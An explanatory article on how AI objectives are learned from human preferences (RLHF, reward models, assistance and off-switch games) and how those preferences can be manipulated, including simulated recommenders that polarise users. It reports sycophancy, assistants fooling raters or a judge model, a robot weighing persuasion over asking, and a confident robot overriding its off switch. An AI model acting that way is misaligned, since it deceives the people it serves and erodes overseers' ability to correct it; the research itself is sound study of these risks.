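# AI objectives built from human preferences, and how those preferences can be manipulated

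## How human preferences become an AI system's objective

AI systems with preference-based objectives learn what to do from people's choices, ratings and clicks, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in advance. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work this way, as do most recommender systems. This approach lets developers train systems for tasks that nobody can define exactly, such as giving a helpful answer or picking an interesting video. However, the system also talks to the people it learns from, or decides what they see, so it may change what they want, what they believe or what feedback they give. The company behind the system can also change what it learns by choosing whose answers count, and other people can do so by giving false answers.

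### From written goals to preferences

In reinforcement learning, the technique behind much of this work, a system tries out actions, receives a number after each, and adjusts itself to receive higher numbers. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function, and the rule by which the system picks its actions is its policy. In a video game, the designer can use the score as the reward, but household tasks are harder. A designer who wants a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg must write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, even though a person watching could see at once whether the table is clean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that a simple formula of this kind will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

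Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, built their method on this ability to recognise good behaviour. Using a person's verdicts directly as the reward would have taken too much human time, because the system being trained needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward function to these answers while the system trained to maximise it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which would be hard to specify in a hand-written reward.

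Here, a preference is a person's ranking of outcomes or answers. Economists often express such a ranking as a utility function, which gives a higher number to whatever the person ranks higher. Reward is also a number attached to outcomes, but it is used to train the system rather than to describe the person, so a system can raise its reward while lowering the person's utility. The developer cannot observe preferences or utility directly, only feedback such as a choice between two answers, a thumbs-up or a click. Anyone whose feedback is used in training is a rater, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.

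Inferring preferences from feedback is an old problem in economics. Stated preferences are what people report when asked, and revealed preferences are what an observer infers from their behaviour. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes faults in both. People may misreport what they like, and the wording of a question can sway them. Behaviour can also mislead, because people with limited time and knowledge do not always choose what they would like best. The paper also cites a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot separate a person's preferences from her degree of rationality. Someone who eats crisps every evening may like crisps more than being healthy, or may prefer being healthy but lack self-control, and her behaviour fits both accounts. An analyst can use the data to decide between them only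 after assuming something about how people ought to choose.

Recommender systems rely mainly on revealed preferences, because ratings have proved less useful for predicting what users will do. The judgements used to train chatbots combine stated and revealed preferences, since the rater answers a question, as in a survey, but does so by choosing between responses.

### Learning a reward from choices

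The general method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is to fit a reward function to raters' choices and then train the policy to score well on it. The fitted function, called a reward model, takes the place of the raters during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the version for language models in three steps.

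1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them, using some 13,000 prompts. The result is the base model for what follows.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. Every pair within a ranking counts as one comparison, so nine answers yield 36. A reward model learned to predict which answer of a pair the rater had preferred.
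3. The language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 with no rater present. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

The contractors had passed a screening test and had detailed instructions, yet they agreed with one another in only 72.6% of comparisons. They were also not the users who had written the prompts, so they could misinterpret what those users meant.

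Since raters disagree, the reward model has to turn frequencies into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as r(A) rises further above r(B). Christiano and colleagues compare this model to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts r to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

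If 75% of raters choose A over B, the odds are three to one, and the reward gap that reproduces them is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap also depends on how often raters are assumed to make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which raises the gap implied by the same 75% to about 1.25, because some of the votes for B are then treated as mistakes.

This step loses much of the information about what raters prefer. A gap of 1.1 may mean that three quarters of the raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that every rater wavers and picks A three times in four. The level of the reward carries no information either, so two terrible answers can have the same gap as two excellent ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes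 neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

The last step sets the policy against the reward model, with a brake. Training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, base model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base model, and β sets how hard the training pushes. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the brake. The reward model is accurate only for answers of the kind that raters saw, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The problem has an exact solution, here in the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*:

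policy(y) is proportional to base(y) × exp(β r(y))

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward r. (Rafailov and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, so their formula has r/β where this one has βr.) With only two answers, A and B, training multiplies the base model's odds of A by e raised to β times the gap, which is A's reward minus B's. If the gap is ln 3, the odds are multiplied by 3 when β = 1 and by 9 when β = 2.

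| | Base model gives A 50% of the time | Base model gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 75% | 25% |
| β = 2 | 90% | 50% |
| β = 3 | 96% | 75% |

If the base model produces A and B equally often, training with β = 1 makes the policy reproduce the raters' split exactly. Stronger training exaggerates the split, even when nobody has interfered with anything. At β = 2, the policy produces B only one time in ten, although a quarter of raters preferred it. The starting point still matters, as the right-hand column shows. A base model that rarely produces A needs β = 2 just to reach an even split.

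Real training only approximates this solution, and some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, rearranges the formula so that a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons. This removes a training stage and saves a good deal of computing, but the system still depends on the same raters.

### Four points of tampering

Some rewards don't come from people. For a programming task, the reward may come from tests that the code must pass, and for a theorem, from a proof checker. Shapira and colleagues observe that if such a reward favours wrong answers, somebody has specified it badly. But a reward model trained on human preferences may favour wrong answers even when it accurately reflects its raters' preferences. Anyone who can affect the raters, or the record of their preferences, can therefore affect the objective.

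Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about savings. Answer A recommends an investment fund, and answer B recommends a deposit account. 75 raters choose A and 25 choose B. The share choosing A could rise to 90% in four different ways.

Fifteen of the raters who chose B have come to like financial risk, perhaps after weeks of talking with an assistant that made it sound exciting. Their preferences have changed, so they now rank the outcomes differently.

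The fifteen want a safe return as much as before, but answer A has wrongly convinced them that the fund cannot lose money. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a mild form of this. Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because that tone led raters to approve of false answers.

Feedback can be manipulated without changing what raters want or believe. The assistant may beg for a good rating, or raters who own shares in a fund the assistant discusses may misreport what they think of its answer.

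The developer changes the data set, while the raters choose as before, by counting each choice of A three times, which turns 75 against 25 into 225 against 25.

In all four cases the reward model receives the same 90%, and the reward gap grows from ln 3 to ln 9, about 2.2. At β = 2, the trained policy then recommends the fund about 99% of the time, up from 90%. The reward model is the same for all four histories, but they need very different remedies. Accurate information corrects a belief but doesn't change a developer's weights, and an audit of the data set would not detect that fifteen people have acquired a taste for risk.

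In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) acknowledge that researchers, themselves included, often blur the first two by using "preference manipulation" to cover the manipulation of beliefs as well. The four points can also affect one another. In *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (2022), they cite an experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who asked people for their views and then secretly altered the recorded answers. Many participants then adjusted their views to fit the false record, so the falsified feedback changed their preferences. Ashton and Franklin conclude that when a system keeps learning from its users, an observer cannot tell whether it serves them well or has altered them until they are easy to serve. They see this as a problem for any proposal that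 treats behaviour as the source of information about preferences, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines.

How far a system will exploit these openings depends on its training. Carroll and colleagues expect that RLHF without further constraints gives a system an incentive to win raters' approval by any available means, including sycophancy (the tendency to affirm what a user believes or does when this is not warranted). But the basic pipeline limits which means are rewarded. InstructGPT's training dealt with one prompt and one answer at a time, scored by a reward model that no answer could influence, so slowly changing a rater's tastes would not have increased the policy's reward. Training does reward whatever makes a single answer win its comparison, which a plausible falsehood can do. Influence over months is rewarded when the reward covers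 a long series of interactions, or when developers repeat the cycle with fresh feedback from people who have been using the system.

### When a preference shift is manipulation

A preference shift is any change in what a person prefers, good or bad, whatever caused it. Schooling, friendships, novels and illnesses all cause shifts, and an AI system that never caused one would be nearly useless. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible change, and both from outright manipulation. They base the distinction on two further kinds of preference.

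Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences. A person may have racist instincts and wish to be rid of them. Ashton and Franklin also give the examples of a film that someone enjoys but would rather not enjoy, and of one author's own dislike of mushrooms, which he regrets because he feels he is missing something. If a recommender led him to like mushrooms, he would welcome the change. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences change. Most people accept changes that come from learning or deliberate self-improvement, and reject those that come from subliminal influence or induced addiction. Franklin and colleagues hold that the way a preference changes matters even when the person approves of the result. On their account, a change is permissible when it respects both kinds of preference, and it becomes manipulation when someone deliberately changes another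 person's preferences by means that person has not consented to.

The account gives authority to the person affected, which is both its appeal and its difficulty. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could first influence a person's meta-preferences and then obtain the approval it had produced. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a faint wish to be different should not automatically override a strong first-order liking. A company that would have to ask its users also has its own interests. For example, Carroll and colleagues imagine Meta asking users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and the answer might well be less than the company would like.

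Carroll and colleagues focus on the AI system. They identify four criteria in earlier definitions of manipulation and find problems with each.

A system has an *incentive* for some behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. An incentive to influence a person's state of mind requires a causal path from the system's action, through that state of mind, to its reward. A recommender has such a path because it can hold users' attention more easily when they become more predictable. The criterion is useful because designers can change incentives, but a system can have an incentive without acting on it.

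A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense does not imply consciousness. One proposed test counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and the action was at least as good as any of them according to the system's own world model and utility function. This test is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can readily inspect either. Without the intent criterion, however, a system that stumbled once on a covert, harmful and profitable trick while exploring at random would count as a manipulator.

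*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a precondition of manipulation. In their view, someone who knows of the influence is being persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she does not.

An action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Whether a system has harmed her therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison. If the baseline is her initial state, every large change is suspect, including the news reader becoming better informed. If the baseline is how she would have developed without the system, someone must decide what "without" means (a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed) and whether that development would have been any good. A program that orders mathematics exercises is designed to change its students' beliefs, and they benefit from the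 change.

Other writers give up covertness more readily than any other criterion for manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) offers the guilt trip as a counterexample, since its target may see exactly what is happening and still give in. Ashton and Franklin also hold that a person can be manipulated while fully aware of it. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes a different criterion, which *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies to chatbots. He defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and whose form is not explained by an aim to show the other person reasons. This definition requires indifference to reasons but not lying. RLHF raises a concern under this test because it rewards approval equally whether a good argument or a flattering phrase secured it.

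Accounts of manipulation also differ in how they treat harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as a process that bypasses or weakens the target's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion supplies evidence the target can examine. It holds that manipulation always does some wrong, even if it fails or leaves the person no worse off. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is narrower, prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

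Judging a system by how often it uses manipulative cues can give a different verdict from judging it by how many people change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, in which the model Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so regulators using different standards would sometimes object to different conversations. Counting changed minds has a further limitation because it includes people convinced by honest argument.

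Another option is to limit how much a system influences people, whatever its motives or methods. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a bound on how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from the course they would have taken under some reference policy. Applying this bound does not require a theory of intent, but it does require choosing a reference policy, which brings back the dispute over baselines. The bound would also permit a lie that shifts preferences only slightly.

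Raters who judge the same moral question at different times may judge it differently. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that if they have thought the question over, training should give more weight to their later answers, but if they are merely inconsistent, it should use methods that tolerate random error. Developers therefore need to know why the answers changed, even when no one suspects manipulation, and a record of clicks does not contain that information.

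## The assistance game: a machine that is uncertain what people want

RLHF produces a reward function, and the model is then trained as if that function were correct. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a different design, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are. He and his colleagues turned the proposal into a mathematical model, the assistance game. A machine that plays this game well has a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off. But the standard version of the game assumes that nothing the machine does can change what the person wants.

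### The three principles and the game

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people specify an objective and build a machine to pursue it. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, argues that this works on a chessboard but rarely in the real world, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a faulty objective would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to correct it. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) offers three principles for a replacement:

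1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What the machine learns about them comes, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" in the economist's broad sense, to mean anything a person might find more or less desirable. In a passage Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says he wants machines to bring people the right pizza and avoid accidentally destroying the human race, and that he isn't asking them to resolve moral dilemmas. He also doesn't propose one set of values for everybody. In principle, a machine could keep a separate model of each person on Earth and treat all its predictions as uncertain.

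Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) expressed these ideas as a game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. This method has two faults as a way of helping people. A robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. The method also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as if she were alone, whereas someone teaching a robot may slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

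The game has two players, a human and a robot, and runs as follows.

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes the human's preferences. The human observes θ. The robot has only a prior, that is, a probability for each possible value.
2. Both players observe the current state, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Each also sees what the other did.
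4. The two actions change the state, and the players return to step 2. θ stays the same throughout.

Since the robot's payoff is the human's own reward, it has to estimate θ to do well. It does this with Bayes' rule:

P(θ given her action) is proportional to P(her action given θ) × P(θ)

The first factor on the right is a model of how a person with preferences θ would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when both players follow the best joint plan, the robot can choose its actions using only the current state and its updated beliefs about θ.

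In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies, and the robot learns what she values from what she makes. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Her best choice for her own turn is two paperclips, worth 1.04. But if the robot began with all values of θ equally likely and assumed she was maximising the value of her own two items, it would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, her own turn is worth 1, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.04 on her own turn raises the total from 47.84 to 51.

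### Why uncertainty leads to deference

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same approach to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering one action but does not know the action's value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

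Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because she knows which case holds and will stop the action if it would leave her 20 worse off. Her decision gives the robot information it lacks. The paper proves that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. If the robot is certain which it is, it gains nothing by waiting.

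This result depends on the human being good at judging the action. Suppose she is equally likely to decide wrongly in both cases. In the next table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20 while the robot's confidence varies. The last column gives the error rate above which the robot does better by deciding alone.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
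|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99% confident will therefore ignore a person who errs one time in twenty. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But a robot whose confidence is misplaced will ignore the person for the same reason. Designers can't simply make the robot very uncertain, because it would then be of little use, and in the paper's simulations this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that in their model the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision at the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, collect the information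 elsewhere and then decide whether to act.

### When the machine can change the preferences

In both models the robot can learn the human's preferences but cannot alter them. The following addition is an illustration and is not part of the published games. Give the robot one more option. For a cost of 1, it can persuade her to like the action, so that she values it at +10 whichever case held at the start. The value of persuasion then depends on which preferences the designer counts:

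- by her later preferences: 10 − 1 = 9
- by her original preferences: −2 − 1 = −3

Waiting was worth 6, so the robot should persuade her in the first case and ask her in the second, even though the conversation and the action would be the same in both. The game therefore needs a rule for whose preferences count, and when. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning implies one by fixing θ at the start. That rule protects her from manipulation, but it also gives no weight to a change of mind that she has thought through and would defend.

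A designer might leave open whether the person's original or later preferences count, and let the robot weigh both answers by their probability. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe why this is risky. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the original preferences count, but could persuade her to value the action at +1,000. Persuasion is then worth 0.01 × 999 + 0.99 × (−3), or about 7, which again beats asking. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, where a small probability of an enormous reward outweighs everything else. Capping the strength of preferences would help. If she could not value the action above +10, the robot would have to be more than 75% sure that later preferences count before persuasion beat asking.

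In his essay, Russell lists the "plasticity of human preferences" among the open problems of his approach. He says philosophers need to work out how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time, and engineers need to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He believes social media algorithms already manipulate their users in a similar way.

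The assistance game may also give a machine more ways to influence people than RLHF does, because it encourages conversation. For example, a cooking robot might learn from a person who strongly prefers pizza to lasagne. Under the simplest form of RLHF, the robot cooks several dinners and she ranks them afterwards. If it never manages to bake a pizza, she may settle for lasagne, but she would presumably still choose pizza if she could. In an assistance game, they cook dinner together, and the robot asks questions and responds to her answers. It needs the questions to find out what she wants, but a leading question or a remark that lasagne is healthier or more popular may change her mind. If the robot's objective counts her new preferences, a robot that finds lasagne easier to make than pizza gains by talking her into lasagne. Some changes would be welcome, such as when she doubts an exotic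 recipe and then loves the dish.

*Humanity Compatible* (Wright, 2023) raises a different objection, based on Kant's moral philosophy. In Wright's example, a patient refuses a treatment she needs because she fears the pain. A machine built to satisfy preferences may infer that she "really wants" the treatment and force or manipulate her into having it. Wright grants that a strong preference against being manipulated would prevent this, but thinks the machine would still treat her like a child refusing medicine. Wright instead proposes a machine that first respects her decision and then helps her overcome her fear. The problem arises when the machine treats her refusal as a mistake, even if it doesn't change what she wants.

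### Separating preferences from mistakes

To treat a refusal as a mistake, the machine needs some account of when people make mistakes, and behaviour alone cannot supply one, as with the person who eats crisps every evening. To prove this, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the outcome, her policy π = p(R). Even an observer who knew how she would act in every possible situation could explain her policy in several ways:

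- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants nothing at all, and would behave this way whatever her reward function was.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and always chooses the worst option by her own standards.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these seemingly absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward function. By this measure the absurd accounts are among the simplest, because they need little beyond a description of her behaviour. A realistic account needs much more detail, such as how much an irrelevant number sways her when she buys chocolate and how much it sways her when she buys wine. Any realistic pair also has a mirror image, in which both the planner and the reward function are reversed. The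 mirror image predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple, so simplicity cannot even establish whether she likes something or hates it.

In their poker example, a player's call has two less extreme explanations. Alice holds a very strong hand that only four tens would beat, and Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that four tens are unlikely. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but either explains the call. Watching her in other games would help a human observer, but only because that observer already makes many assumptions about how people think.

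Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour. They argue that since people often agree when judging one another's wishes and errors, they must share such assumptions, and researchers may be able to find a small set that suffices. In the assistance game, the assumptions are part of the first factor in Bayes' rule, which models how a person with given preferences would behave. If that model is wrong, the robot can become more confident as it observes her and still be wrong about what she wants.

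A more accurate model carries a different risk, because it also shows where a person is easy to exploit. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. Write D for the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and E for the squared distance between its tricks and the tricks that work on this user. The simulation sets

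P(user watches to the end) = e^(−D − E)

value to the user of watching = 10 − 100D

where 0 is the value of doing something else. Take two invented videos. The first has D = 0.05 and E = 0.6, so the user finishes it 52% of the time and watching is worth +5. The second suits the user less but has better tricks, with D = 0.15 and E = 0.1. The user finishes it 78% of the time, and watching is worth −5. The recommender chooses the second.

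In a simulation of 150 users, a recommender given both users' preferences and their irrationalities got its video watched about 77% of the time, with an average value to the user of about −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got it watched 46% of the time, with an average value of about +3. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of preferences, and that machines should preferably learn preferences directly. The negative values depend on the formula, which makes watching a modestly mismatched video worse than doing something else. The first recommender also chose videos to get views, whereas the machine in an assistance game acts to increase the user's own reward. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what a company could do with a model of people's weaknesses than of how a machine in an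 assistance game would behave.

### Replies and recent work

Supporters of assistance games answer that RLHF is worse in this respect. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF rewards an assistant for fooling its raters, whereas in an assistance game the payoff depends on the person's true reward, not her feedback. An assistant there would gain nothing from savers' approval if it had wrongly convinced them that a fund cannot lose money. This is a good reply when the assistant manipulates beliefs or feedback, but when it manipulates preferences, the reply works only if the true reward stays fixed.

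Researchers have also made the human in the game more realistic. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a faster way to solve the game that no longer requires the human to be rational. Russell mentions versions with several people and with people who don't know their own preferences. These versions don't assume that people are perfectly rational, but someone still has to supply a model of how people err.

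Laidlaw and colleagues learned such a model from data. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant predicts the blueprint and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. To build the human models, the researchers recorded 18 sessions with five people. Models that assumed people simply pursue the goal were much faster at building than real people and predicted their actions badly, so the researchers combined imitation of the recordings with planning.

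With this simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The researchers did not test a full RLHF system, which they thought would be hard to adapt to the game. The participants were copying a blueprint, so the assistant had no opportunity to change what they wanted.

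The same paper outlines how the method could replace RLHF for language models, though Laidlaw and colleagues have not tested the scheme. The messages in a chat would be the two players' actions, and a written task description would replace θ. One language model would play the user, while another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that only convinced the simulated user of its success would still receive a low score. It would also have a reason to ask clarifying questions, since the score covers the whole conversation. For programming, the score could come from tests that the user never sees. Because the task description is fixed before the chat begins, the assistant would gain nothing by talking the user into an easier task, but it would also lose points for following a user who had sensibly changed her mind. It could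 also raise its score by deceiving the judge model.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, lets preferences change from round to round. It gives efficient learning methods for both players. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. However, the whole sequence of preferences must be settled before play begins. A person can want coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, but the assistant's actions cannot be the reason she wants tea. The paper proves "fundamental limitations" on what an assistant can learn when preferences respond to earlier rounds. The model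 also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round. With a real person, it could only estimate the reward from her feedback.

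## Recommender systems that learn from clicks

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or articles a person sees and learns mainly from what the person then does. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that platforms largely pick the items they expect to generate the most views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. The system therefore infers preferences from engagement, which is also the reward it learns to increase. Unlike the assistant in the standard assistance game, a recommender can change the preferences it is learning about.

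### The claim about predictable users

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises the probability of a click does better by changing users' preferences than by only learning them, because it can make the preferences more predictable and then supply items that users are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

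An objective based on clicks may reward a recommender system for changing its users, even if no deployed system has ever learned to do so.

A hypothetical example shows how the incentive arises. A moderate reader clicks on 30% of left-wing articles and 30% of right-wing ones, so the recommender gets 30 clicks per 100 articles whichever it shows her. A committed partisan clicks on 60% of the articles from his own side and almost none from the other, so the recommender gets 60 clicks per 100 articles by showing him only his own side. Suppose that ten articles, each with only a 10% chance of a click, would turn the moderate into a partisan. The recommender would lose two clicks during the conversion and gain 0.3 clicks per article afterwards, so it would more than recover the loss after seven more articles. The incentive exists only if the recommender maximizes clicks over many articles rather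 than just the next click.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two further reasons why a recommender gains more from some preferences than from others. The platform may have more content that satisfies them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

Users can also become more predictable even when nothing rewards the system for changing them. Ashton and Franklin describe how a recommender that favours popular items makes them even more popular, and how people come to like what they see often. Together, these effects make users more alike and easier to predict.

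### Simulated recommenders that change their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news site's recommender may lead readers to develop new interests, or cause readers whose clicks are hard to predict to leave. Both changes raise the recommender's accuracy without making it better at its intended task.

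Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *revealed* if a system with enough capacity and training would learn to act on it, and *hidden* if no amount of either would make it do so. For example, a recommender has a hidden incentive to change its audience if its training doesn't account for how today's articles affect tomorrow's audience. A developer may reveal this incentive by accident, and the recommender could then learn to change its audience.

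Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that counts only the current reward should always defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per round and constant cooperation earns 0. Ordinary learners did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often cooperated even though the reward function had not changed, because copies that had cooperated earlier had higher rewards when the worst were replaced.

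Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even without population-based training and while counting only the current reward. Krueger and colleagues explain that the algorithm tended to repeat its last action, so its estimate of each action's value included the effects of having taken the same action in the previous round. A developer therefore cannot be sure that a short horizon will hide the incentive.

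In their simulated news site, whenever the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, readers of that type become more interested in its topic. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article appeals to them. Over 20 trials, recommenders that used population-based training became accurate faster than ordinary ones, and they changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers also shifted faster, typically until only one type was left. Ordinary recommenders changed readers too, because the simulation makes some change unavoidable. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and it caused less shift below that level.

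As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's influence would go to another. This worked well in the simple game but poorly on the news site.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender with a long horizon. It defines "user tampering" as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and observes only the user's clicks. A strongly left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Each right-wing article she sees makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to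 a limit of 75%.

With left-wing users, the trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they were by then more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarise, it stayed close to their initial tastes. It followed the same strategies with kinds of users that were not in its training.

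Tampering earned only about as much reward as a crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative policy even though harmless ones did nearly as well. However, they deliberately used a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy, and their environment has only three sources and 30 steps. An industrial system choosing among millions of items has no guarantee of finding such a small gain.

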